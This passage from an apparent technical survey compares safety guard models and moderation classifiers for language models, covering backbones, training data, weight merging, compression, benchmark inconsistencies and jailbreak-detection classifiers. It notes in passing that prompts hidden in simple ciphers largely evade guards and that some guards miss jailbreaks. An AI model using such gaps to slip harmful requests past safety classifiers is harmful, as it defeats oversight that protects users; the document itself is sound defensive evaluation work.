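| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| NemotronGuard | 8 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
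| Llama Guard 3 | 1 → 8 | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 → 9 | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |

(*TRACE* lists the larger PolyGuard as 8B.)

Guards built on Qwen took the top five places on prompts and the top seven on replies. In every guard series with several sizes, larger versions scored higher on all three kinds of text.

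The gain from size was sometimes negligible, though. YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.24 on prompts with 0.6 billion parameters and 88.27 with 8 billion, and the small version was slightly ahead on English prompts. An operator who screens only prompts would therefore gain almost nothing from the large version, whose weights take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with about 1.2 for the small one.

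Size mattered more on reasoning traces, where the larger YuFeng-XGuard scored nearly eight points higher. One likely reason is that a trace may contain a long discussion of a harmful act that ends in a refusal, so the guard has to follow an argument instead of recognizing a dangerous request.

Size also seemed to matter for prompts hidden in a simple code, such as a cipher that shifts every letter. On these, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 2 to 25 to 44 as its size went from 0.6 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. However, the small YuFeng-XGuard scored 46, so training can evidently make up for size here. None of these scores is good. The two ShieldGemma guards scored higher, at 47, possibly by flagging everything, since they have identical results on the coded prompts, traces and replies.

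### Why TRACE can't rank the backbones

Llama Guard 3 8B and NemotronGuard are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but they scored 73.1 and 86.0 on prompts. That 13-point gap is more than twice the gap between NemotronGuard and the best Qwen guard. So what Meta and NVIDIA did differently after choosing the backbone affected the scores more than NVIDIA's choice of Llama over Qwen could have.

Differences in the amount of training data could largely explain the ranking by family. The Qwen guards tested on *TRACE* trained on between 200,000 and 2.8 million examples, compared with 10,500 for ShieldGemma and 86,759 for WildGuard. NemotronGuard, with 514,617, is the only guard from another family known to have trained on a comparable amount, and its results came close to those of the Qwen guards.

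*TRACE* compares Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, which share a backbone, to look for an effect of training data. YuFeng-XGuard trained on more than twice as many examples and did better on traces and replies, but not on prompts. The paper calls this result suggestive rather than causal, because data quality, labeling and fine-tuning also differ. The same caution applies to its conclusion that the backbone is a key factor. Alderete and colleagues complain more generally that published comparisons of guards change several things at once, and that the popular open guards differ in size, data and training method as well as in backbone.

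The test may also have favored some guards. YuFeng-XGuard shares several developers with S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts, and Octopus was trained on S-Eval. One of the three labeling models was a Qwen model, and Qwen models also labeled Qwen3Guard's training data. These overlaps don't fully explain the results, since Octopus ranked only eleventh on prompts despite its size and its training on S-Eval.

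Some of the low scores seem to come from faults in the set-up. *TRACE* reports that ShieldGemma's recall was much higher than its precision, and the 2-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 49.4 on prompts, so its precision was below 49%. But PolyGuard's precision and error rates imply that about 53% of the prompts are unsafe. The prompts ShieldGemma flagged were therefore unsafe less often than prompts picked at random would be. A working guard shouldn't do that, so these scores are weak evidence about Gemma as a backbone.

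Another family can also come out on top when the tests change. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models, which *TRACE* did not test, held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A 5-billion-parameter version came third. Featherless reports an average F1 of 0.83 on five public datasets for SGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard also built on Granite. SGuard beat Llama Guard 4 on several of those datasets.

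### Changing only the backbone

A fair test of backbones would train them all on the same examples. For family, the closest comparison is Xuan and colleagues' version of WildGuard, retrained on Gemma 2 9B. It scored about one point lower than the original on both prompts and replies, although the original uses Mistral 7B, an older and smaller model. The two teams may have trained their guards differently, so the gap doesn't show that Mistral is better, but it does suggest that a newer backbone doesn't reliably improve a guard when the data stays the same.

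Elesedy and colleagues trained three LoRA-Guards, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The models' F1 scores on BeaverTails differed by only two points, and the 3-billion-parameter model ranked messages best on ToxicChat, which was not in their training data.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a more extreme comparison, between Mistral 7B and Lite-Oute-1-300M-Instruct, a chat model with 300 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned both on the same two datasets for 20 passes at the same learning rate and kept the best checkpoint of each. The larger model had no significant advantage on either dataset, so they continued with the smaller one.

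The shared learning rate may have hurt Mistral's results, because a rate that suits a 300-million-parameter model can be too high for one more than 20 times its size. Both models were also tested on data from the same sources as their training data, where a small model can do well by learning those sources' patterns. A larger model's wider knowledge should help more with unfamiliar slang, drugs or scams, though this is not guaranteed, since a November 2025 test found that some smaller guards outperformed larger ones from the same family.

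These tests suggest that model family makes little difference once the data is fixed, although the evidence is thin. A small backbone is often enough for ordinary prompts in a familiar style. A larger one is easier to justify when the guard has to judge long replies or reasoning traces.

### Base or instruct?

A base model continues text, so it may not treat a question about safety as something to answer. *Shieldstral* reports that Mistral's backbone, the base version of Ministral 3B, flagged nothing in the validation set for fine-grained policies when tested before any fine-tuning. Its recall and F1 were zero, and its accuracy of 37.8% was the share of items whose correct answer was "no".

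The base model may still have had some ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. Shieldstral's score compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the model may have given "no" the higher probability on every item while scoring the harmful ones slightly higher. A lower threshold would then have revealed some ability. Instruct models without guard training have done much better on other tests. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' Llama 3.1 chat model had an average F1 of 0.738.

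An operator with no labels should therefore start from an instruct model. It's less clear which checkpoint is better for a developer with plenty of training data. Mistral started from a base model, while Roblox and NVIDIA started from instruct models. A guard built on a base model lacks safety tuning for chat. Inan and colleagues give this as the main reason Llama Guard may write unsafe continuations when given text other than a classification prompt. An instruct model has already been trained to refuse some requests, and that training may conflict with the operator's policy.

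Mistral trained Shieldstral from only one of the two starting points, but blended some of the instruct model into the finished guard by weight merging, which combines the weights of two models of the same shape to make a third. The simplest version takes a weighted average. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.25. Merging usually works only when the models descend from the same checkpoint, because otherwise the weight in a given position may serve a different function in each. It needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either original.

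Mistral used a variant called spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. It treats two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, as arrows with an angle θ between them and moves a fraction t of the way along the arc from one to the other:

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] w₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] w₂

SLERP is meant to keep the arrow from shrinking. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while SLERP at t = 0.5 gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. When two models are nearly the same, the angle between their arrows is small, so SLERP and plain averaging give almost identical results.

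The table shows how F1 changed when Mistral merged in the instruct model at a weight of 10%. "Generated pairs" are the synthetic examples that taught Shieldstral to tell similar categories apart.

| Guard trained on | Aegis 2.0, alone | Aegis 2.0, merged | Fine-grained policies, alone | Fine-grained policies, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 88.5 | 88.5 | 61.1 | 65.3 |
| Public data and generated pairs | 87.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

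The only sizable gain was 4.2 points, for the guard that had not been trained on fine-grained questions. Its recall rose from 46.0% to 50.7%, and its precision rose slightly. Mistral credits the instruct model's ability to follow instructions, which is plausible because this guard had the most room to improve at handling specific questions. Once the guard had been trained on the generated pairs, the gain fell to a few tenths of a point, which could be noise.

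The finished Shieldstral is 60% the guard trained on everything, 30% the guard trained on public data and 10% the instruct model. It scored 88.0 on Aegis 2.0 and 88.7 on the fine-grained policies. Most of the improvement on the fine-grained policies must come from combining the two guards, since adding only the instruct model to the stronger guard had raised that score by just 0.2.

### Starting from an existing guard

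Starting from an existing guard model can reduce the training data needed for a new dataset. Llama Guard matched plain Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat after training on 20% of the data, while Llama 2 7B was trained on all of it. Inan and colleagues also trained both models on 10%, 50% and 100% of the data, and Llama Guard did better when both had the same amount.

Some of this head start comes from already knowing the output format. Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat before any of this training, whereas Llama 2 couldn't produce a valid verdict. But the full training set of about 5,000 messages should be enough to teach a model to write "safe" or "unsafe", so Llama Guard's lead after training on all of it probably reflects what it had already learned about harm. ToxicChat's definition of a toxic message differs from Meta's policy, but the two overlap enough for the earlier training to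 help.

The result can be different when the new rules have little in common with the old ones. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CompanionGuard, a guard for AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Its 13-category policy includes familiar harms, such as self-harm and hate speech, but also harm within the relationship, such as manipulation, control and infidelity. For example, a companion in an exclusive relationship with a user breaks the infidelity rule if it says, "I spent last night with someone else, and I think I love him." Most general guards would have no rule against this.

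The researchers trained three models on the same 16,846 examples, using the same rank-16 adapter settings, one pass through the data and one random seed. The test had 857 examples, 528 of them unsafe. Each guard's accuracy and F1 determine how many unsafe and safe examples it flagged, and the recall and FPR below come from those counts.

| Starting point | F1 before training | F1 after | Recall after | FPR after |
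|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 35.4 | 77.5 | 74% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | Not given | 75.3 | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56.1 | 69.9 | 62% | 25% |

Qwen3Guard performed much better than Llama Guard before training but much worse afterward, so a team that chose its starting checkpoint by running the available guards on its own data would have picked the wrong one.

Qwen3Guard also had a lower F1 than the plain Qwen3 model, which suggests that its guard training made it a worse starting point, though the last two columns make this less certain. Plain Qwen3 caught more of the unsafe replies but wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe ones. Because 62% of the test replies are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 76.2, slightly above plain Qwen3's score. The average of recall and the share of safe replies passed is 68% for Qwen3Guard and 65% for plain Qwen3, so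 Qwen3Guard was the better starting point by that measure.

The category scores are better evidence of a handicap. Liao and colleagues also averaged F1 over the 13 categories and the safe class, and plain Qwen3 scored 64.0, Qwen3Guard 59.5 and Llama Guard 68.3. Qwen3Guard had learned its own categories from more than a million examples, and one pass through fewer than 17,000 new ones may not have been enough to replace them. The learning rate was also only a fifth of the one in the Roblox recipe, which would make the old categories harder to replace.

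Llama Guard's training may have suited this task better because Meta built the series to take a list of categories as input, whereas Qwen3Guard normally works with a fixed policy. CompanionGuard's prompt contains such a list, so Llama Guard could apply its existing ability to use written categories to new ones. This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments didn't include training a plain Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama Guard's lead could also come from the Llama model family.

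An existing guard is therefore most likely to help when the new examples extend rules it was already trained on. In Karne's work with Qwen3Guard, for example, the harms were familiar and only the wording was new, and extra training sharply raised recall. For an unusual policy, a team should probably compare a guard with a plain model of the same family as starting points. This takes little compute once the labels exist. CompanionGuard's training took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs.

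### Shrinking a guard to 440 megabytes

Developers who can't find a small enough backbone can shrink a larger one. In 2024, Meta combined three methods to shrink Llama Guard 3 1B into Llama Guard 3 1B INT4, a guard for phones. The original model has about 1.5 billion parameters if the tables for input and output tokens are counted separately.

Pruning removes parts of a network that matter little to its output. Meta cut the number of layers from 16 to 12 and removed about a fifth of the units in each remaining feed-forward part. It then pruned the output table, which works for guards but not for chatbots. A chatbot needs a logit for each of roughly 128,000 tokens, but Llama Guard's answers use only 20. Keeping just those 20 reduced the table from 262.7 million numbers to 40,960.

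Pruning damages a model, so Meta retrained it using distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model, here Llama Guard 3 8B. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7, the student is trained to output 0.7 instead of 1. This helps it learn which messages are borderline, as a guard can from BeaverTails' separate votes.

The third method stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. Each row of a matrix has its own spacing. If the levels in one row are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Meta also applied this rounding during training so that the other weights could adjust to the rounding errors.

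| Stage | Parameters | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.50 billion | 3.0 GB |
| Fewer layers and units | 1.12 billion | 2.2 GB |
| Smaller output table | 0.86 billion | 1.7 GB |
| 4-bit storage | 0.86 billion | 0.44 GB |

About half of the saving comes from the 4-bit storage. On an ordinary Android phone's processor, the guard produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. The delay before the first token matters more than the later speed, because the first token is the verdict. Waiting 2.5 seconds before every message would annoy many users, so developers of a phone app would probably want to run the check alongside the chat model.

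On Meta's own English tests, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the uncompressed version and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Compression almost certainly reduced accuracy, but learning from the teacher seems to have made up for it. The remaining 3.5-point gap to the teacher may be larger on other kinds of text. On *TRACE*'s prompts, the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter guard scored 25 points below the 8-billion-parameter one.

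Meta pruned much more heavily to make Llama Guard 4. Its backbone, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model whose expert layers each contain one shared block that processes every token and sixteen others that each process only some. According to the model description hosted by NVIDIA, Meta kept the shared block, deleted the other sixteen and the router that chooses among them, and trained the pruned model as a guard without further pretraining. In Meta's tests on English replies, recall was 69%, four points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's, and the FPR was 11%, three points lower.

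*TRACE* found the reverse, with Llama Guard 4 behind the older 8-billion-parameter guard on all three kinds of text. The two tests follow different policies, and Meta's matches the one the guard was trained on, which may explain the difference. The shared block may also have lost abilities that depended on the other sixteen, with guard training restoring them only for text like Meta's. Unlike the older guard, Llama Guard 4 can judge images, but its 12 billion parameters are a poor reason to expect better results on text.

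## Guard models compared with standalone moderation classifiers

An operator that wants a small, fast guard can use a standalone moderation classifier instead of shrinking a chat model. These classifiers came before guard models, and most cost less to run. Some use no chat model, and others are available only as a fixed hosted service.

### What the older tools detect

Perspective, which Jigsaw designed for online comments, scores a text for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and users will get no help moving to a replacement. Researchers use Perspective to measure language as well as filter it, and nobody will be able to rerun a study that relied on its scores once the service is gone. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau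 and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for studies of online language and evaluations of language models.

When Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint in 2023, it gave a probability for each of eleven categories, all concerning hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence. *RSafe* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the classifier on more than 150,000 labeled examples and that it works in over 40 languages. Artificial Analysis tested the current version, omni-moderation, in June 2026.

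Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a separate severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *Aetheria* (2025) lists the possible levels as 0, 2, 4 and 6, so an operator has four levels to choose from instead of a continuous score. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation for the service as it stood in June 2026.

In 2023, none of these three services distinguished between a user's message and a chatbot's reply.

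Anyone can also train their own classifier, by fine-tuning an encoder or by using word counts as features. Such a classifier detects whatever its training labels cover, and it can learn to treat prompts and replies differently if the training text marks the speaker.

| Classifier | Detects | Distinguishes user from chatbot? | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Toxic wording in comments | No | Closes on December 31 |
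| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence | Not in 2023 | Available in June |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Not in 2023 | Available in June |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Whatever its labels cover | If trained to | Many free to download |
| Word-count classifier | Whatever its labels cover | If trained to | Cheap to train |

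### Llama Guard's home advantage

When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, Inan and colleagues compared it with two of these services. The scores are AUPRC.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own test, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Llama Guard's own test, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI Moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
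| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

How Llama Guard compared with OpenAI's classifier depended mainly on who had made the test. Llama Guard led by 0.18 on Meta's prompts and trailed slightly on OpenAI's set. On ToxicChat, which neither had trained on, it led by only 0.04.

A guard model has two advantages when its developers test it on their own data. Meta randomly split one collection of prompts, using three quarters to train Llama Guard and the rest to test it, so the model had been trained on thousands of prompts in the same style. Meta's red team had also labeled the whole collection under the same rules, some of which OpenAI's classifier had never been trained to apply.

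OpenAI's classifier did much worse on categories its rules didn't cover. Its AUPRC was 0.666 on prompts about violence and hate, which they did cover, but 0.035 on illegal weapons and 0.085 on controlled substances. Judging by the size of the test set, random scoring would have given about 0.02 and 0.07. The method even favored OpenAI's classifier, because Inan and colleagues removed prompts that broke other rules when testing it on a category, but kept them when testing Llama Guard.

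This makes the comparison weak evidence of which company trained the better classifier, but it is still relevant to an operator that forbids advice on buying guns. That operator needs a classifier that can recognize such advice, and OpenAI's could not.

The services scored far worse at a fixed threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's classifier caught 25% of the unsafe prompts, for an F1 of 0.389, and Perspective caught 22%. Azure caught 52%, for an F1 of 0.623. About 48% of the prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.65, higher than all three. OpenAI's AUPRC of 0.764 suggests that the threshold caused much of its poor result, and that a lower one would have caught many more unsafe prompts.

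Inan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a prompt similar to Llama Guard's. It caught 95% of the unsafe prompts and had an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.872 for Llama Guard. GPT-4's result is better evidence for the chat-model approach than Llama Guard's own score, because GPT-4 had no training on Meta's labels. A capable model given the rules seems to achieve most of Llama Guard's performance without those labels.

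### Artificial Analysis and the choice of instructions

The 2023 figures are out of date because OpenAI has since replaced its classifier and Meta has released three more generations of Llama Guard. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's omni-moderation, twelve guard models and two general chat models on 7,232 prompts, with 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Four of the twelve guard models come from NVIDIA, which partnered with Artificial Analysis on the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

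Artificial Analysis publishes the scores as charts. The most useful part of its article may be the full list of instructions each model received. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard used their built-in formats. The hosted endpoint received only the prompt, because it accepts no instructions. Three guard families are designed to take a policy written by the operator, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each and used it unchanged on all three datasets.

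Those policies differ in ways that could affect the ranking. The policy for IBM's Granite Guardian lists jailbreak attempts as content to block, but the ones for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma don't. ToxicChat labels jailbreaks as toxic, so Granite Guardian had relevant guidance for that dataset that the other two lacked. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy also includes worked examples, such as a harmless question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, which is similar to XSTest's safe questions. Omni-moderation had no equivalent examples.

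ShieldGemma's prompt may have hurt its results. Google designed the model to check content against a stated guideline, and Artificial Analysis put weapons, fraud, self-harm, hate and several other harms into a single guideline. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma gives low probabilities when one prompt contains several policies. A fairer test might run the model once per policy and take the highest score, but that would multiply the running time.

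The headline score is the unweighted average of F1 on the three datasets. This keeps ToxicChat's 5,083 messages from dominating the result, but it gives XSTest's 450 handwritten prompts a third of the weight. The benchmark also leaves out replies, so the scores would not reflect any weakness in judging a chatbot's answer to an innocent question, which was the original complaint against moderation services.

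The speed comparison also depends on the test setup. Artificial Analysis ran every guard on its own high-end GPUs and timed it on the same machine, but it had to call omni-moderation over the internet. Anyone who uses omni-moderation will have that network delay too, but an operator with slower GPUs would see a smaller speed advantage from running its own guard, or none.

### When the rules go beyond hate and violence

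*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard guard model, has a table that includes both of OpenAI's endpoints, Azure, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and human resources. They had language models with weak safety training write violations of each rule, then had each violation rewritten as a harmless text on the same topic.

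The table below gives F1 for some of the 19 systems. The last column is the unweighted average of F1 across the twelve areas that Kang and colleagues report.

| System | Messaging apps | Finance | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older text endpoint | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI, omni-moderation | 22.0 | 16.6 | 59.1 | 16.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
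| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 39.1 | 64.1 | 80.2 | 51.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 33.1 | 23.7 | 61.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 81.6 | 44.1 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 72.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 85.0 | 76.5 |

OpenAI's new moderation endpoint is clearly better than its old one, mostly because it now detects many requests about hacking. It still caught only 9% of the finance violations, which is expected because its categories cover harms such as hate and violence, not insider trading or money laundering. It caught only 15% of the messaging-app violations, even though these are much closer to what a moderation service is for.

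The moderation service Bedrock beat the guard model Llama Guard 3 on average, and despite its chat-model backbone, the guard model ShieldGemma 2B did no better than Azure's moderation service. A classifier's results seem to depend more on what it learned to treat as a violation than on whether its developer offers it as a moderation service or a guard model.

Two features of the test make the low scores look worse. Kang and colleagues used each system's final verdict because Azure and Bedrock don't supply probabilities, so OpenAI's classifier was again tested at its default threshold. Each violation also has a safe counterpart, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67. Only WildGuard and Granite Guardian in the table beat that on average, and several of the others score lower because they flag content sparingly.

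Moderation services do better on the content they were designed for. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* combined several datasets into one test, and its other experiments rely heavily on hate speech and offensive posts. OpenAI's moderator scored an F1 of 0.77 on the combined test, slightly above Llama Guard and ShieldGemma at 0.74. The SafePhi guard scored 0.89, but its developers had fine-tuned it on the same dataset. Its lead over OpenAI's moderator shrank to five points on HateCheck, a separate test of hate speech.

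Broader rules also bring more false alarms. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) describes a test of three classifiers on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2% of the annotated material, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Giving advice is part of a therapist's job, so most of these flags were useless. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged roughly 3%, about the same as the others. An operator who notices the problem can easily fix it by deleting the category from Llama Guard's prompt.

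Guard models have their own gaps in specialized fields. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help hiding risk from investors or lenders. A guard model that recognizes only the ordinary meaning of "haircut" would probably classify the request as safe.

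The researchers' own guard was trained on 56,653 examples, a third of them from finance, medicine and law. It beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies in a test annotated by specialists, but it had an advantage because the test came from the same process as its training data. Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers count a question about arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit) as harmful, although they concede that the practice isn't always illegal.

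### Four scores for one guard

The scores in tables like these are less reliable than they look. Four papers report four different F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 8B on ToxicChat, although the model is a fixed file that anyone can download and the test is public. The two highest scores come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and the Roblox paper, and the other two from *OmniGuard* (2025) and the LoRA-Guard paper.

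| Paper | F1 | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Elesedy and colleagues | 30 | Prompt and reply together, threshold of 0.5 |
| *OmniGuard* | 37.7 | Accuracy of 93.3% |
| Nandwana and colleagues | 50.9 | Prompt only, with a taxonomy |
| *OpenGuardrails* | 53.8 | Listed among prompt tests |

The difference in input, the most obvious explanation for the gap, accounts for part of it at most. Llama Guard 3 classifies the last turn of the conversation, so a toxic prompt followed by a polite refusal counts as safe. But the score that Elesedy and colleagues measured rose only slightly when the replies were removed.

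The instructions could explain more of the difference in results, because each team can give Llama Guard Meta's standard list of categories or write one to suit the dataset. A list that mentions attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules would cover ToxicChat's jailbreaks, while Meta's standard list might not. A missing line break or speaker label can also shift a guard's probabilities.

The threshold is another likely cause. At 0.5, Elesedy and colleagues measured a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.21, or roughly 75 correct flags and 69 false alarms on a test with about 356 toxic messages. If a lower threshold or a better-suited template made the guard flag another 200 messages with the same precision, it would catch about 179 toxic messages in total, and F1 would rise from 0.30 to 0.51. Those 200 messages are only 4% of the test, but they can cause a large change in F1 because so few messages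 are toxic.

The 93.3% accuracy reported in *OmniGuard* is misleading on its own, because a guard that never flagged anything would get 93%. Combined with the F1 of 37.7, it implies that the guard caught about three in ten toxic messages.

OpenAI's older classifier shows how much the choice of threshold can raise a score. Elesedy and colleagues list its F1 on ToxicChat as 0.61, twice their figure for Llama Guard 3. But they took this score from another project's model page, which used a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.5. Somebody had evidently chosen that threshold to suit the classifier, and nobody did the same for Llama Guard.

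Tables that copy scores from earlier papers may also compare results from different tests. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 70.8 in both the Roblox and the *OpenGuardrails* tables, so at least one of the teams probably took the number from an earlier paper. If it comes from the original WildGuard paper, it covers only the human-labeled part of ToxicChat, where F1 is higher.

Llama Guard 3 is not an unlucky exception. The same two papers give NVIDIA's NemoGuard 8B an F1 of 59.5 and 75.6 on ToxicChat. On WildGuardTest prompts, one gives a ShieldGemma model 88.1 and the other gives the 9-billion-parameter version 54.2. (The first table lists the model's size as 7 billion parameters, which matches none of the released versions.)

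A lead of two or three points in such a table therefore means very little unless one team ran every guard and published the settings, and even then the ranking applies only to those settings. An operator choosing between two guards would learn more by running both on a few hundred of its own messages.

### GLiGuard and the case for encoders

Inan and colleagues argued in 2023 that moderation services were limited partly because they ran on small, conventional models. The best evidence against this is GLiGuard, the guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within two points of the best large guard on prompts. It is an encoder, a type of model that can classify text without being able to write replies. In an encoder, a word at the end of a text can change how the model represents a word at the beginning.

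Zaratiana and colleagues put the possible answers into the input. The input lists the tasks, such as prompt safety or type of harm, each followed by its labels, and then gives the text to be judged. The encoder reads all of this at once, so the features it produces for each label depend on the text. A small network turns each label's features into a logit. For "safe" and "unsafe", softmax makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Each of the 14 harm categories gets its own probability, because a message can violate several rules.

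One pass gives the verdict, the harm categories, the type of jailbreak and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused. Llama Guard would need a separate run to score each category. The input resembles a written policy, but Zaratiana and colleagues claim only that operators can combine the tasks and labels the model was trained on. They leave tests of other label sets to future work.

On four sets of replies, GLiGuard had an average F1 of 82.7, just behind Qwen3Guard 8B at 84.1 and ahead of the other five guards. The average hides some large differences:

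| Test | GLiGuard | WildGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench replies | 91.0 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF replies | 84.5 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails replies | 81.1 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| XSTest replies | 74.3 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.0 | 72.1 | 68.8 |

GLiGuard trails WildGuard by 20 points on XSTest, whose prompts use alarming words in harmless questions. GLiGuard's developers say it still overreacts to such words, and they want it to better detect harmful requests framed as role-play.

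GLiGuard's 14-point lead on SafeRLHF is harder to interpret because the table may mix two kinds of F1. Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their scores as macro-averaged F1, the mean of F1 on unsafe texts and F1 on safe ones. But the other guards' scores look like ordinary F1, since WildGuard's 84.4 on BeaverTails and 64.2 on SafeRLHF also appear in the Roblox paper. When 7% of messages are toxic, the hypothetical guard with 80% recall and a 5% FPR has an ordinary F1 of 0.65 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.81. If the table does mix the two, some of GLiGuard's lead comes from the scoring.

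GLiGuard calls a text unsafe if either its safety verdict or any of its harm categories is positive, a rule the developers chose by looking at the benchmarks. The rule raised average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. The gains came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain no safe prompts, so flagging more prompts cannot lower the score there. On the three sets that contain safe prompts, the rule lowered the average from 82.0 to 80.6. NemoGuard leads on those three with 83.1, so GLiGuard is still close to much larger guards. However, an operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably do better without the rule.

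Speed is the main reason to choose GLiGuard. On one A100 GPU, it judged a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard 8B took 426. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. GLiGuard's small size explains only part of the difference. ShieldGemma 27B is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard 8B, yet it took only 85 milliseconds on the short text because it answers with one token, while Qwen3Guard writes several lines. An operator could therefore get much of the speed from a chat-model guard by taking its verdict from a single token.

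The better evidence for encoders comes from training both kinds of model on the same data. Alderete and colleagues compared two 400-million-parameter models this way. With full fine-tuning, the encoder's balanced accuracy was about three points higher than that of a decoder trained to give only a verdict. At this size, a chat-style architecture seems slightly worse for classification. Developers still use it for larger guards, mainly because most large pretrained models are built that way and can follow written instructions.

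### Counting words

Some classifiers use no pretrained language model. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained several of these on jailbreak prompts and compared them with fine-tuned language models.

These classifiers turn a prompt into a long list of numbers using TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the usual version, each word gets the weight

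(how often it occurs in the prompt) × ln(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

With 27,641 training prompts, a word that appears in 25,000 of them is given a weight of 0.1, and one that appears in 100 is given a weight of 5.6. Rare words therefore count for much more than words like "the". Majhi and colleagues weighted pairs of words the same way and, in some versions, short runs of letters. They also added eight simple measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters.

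A standard learning algorithm then learns which numbers are associated with jailbreaks. A support vector machine, or SVM, gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Neither method accounts for the similarity in meaning between words such as "bomb" and "explosive."

The data came from nine public collections. In the first test, Majhi and colleagues mixed all nine and split them at random, so training and test prompts came from the same sources. In the second, they trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five. The table also includes DeBERTa, an encoder, and Gemma 2B, a chat-style model, both fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters.

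| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, unseen sources | Recall, unseen sources | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | $2.77 |
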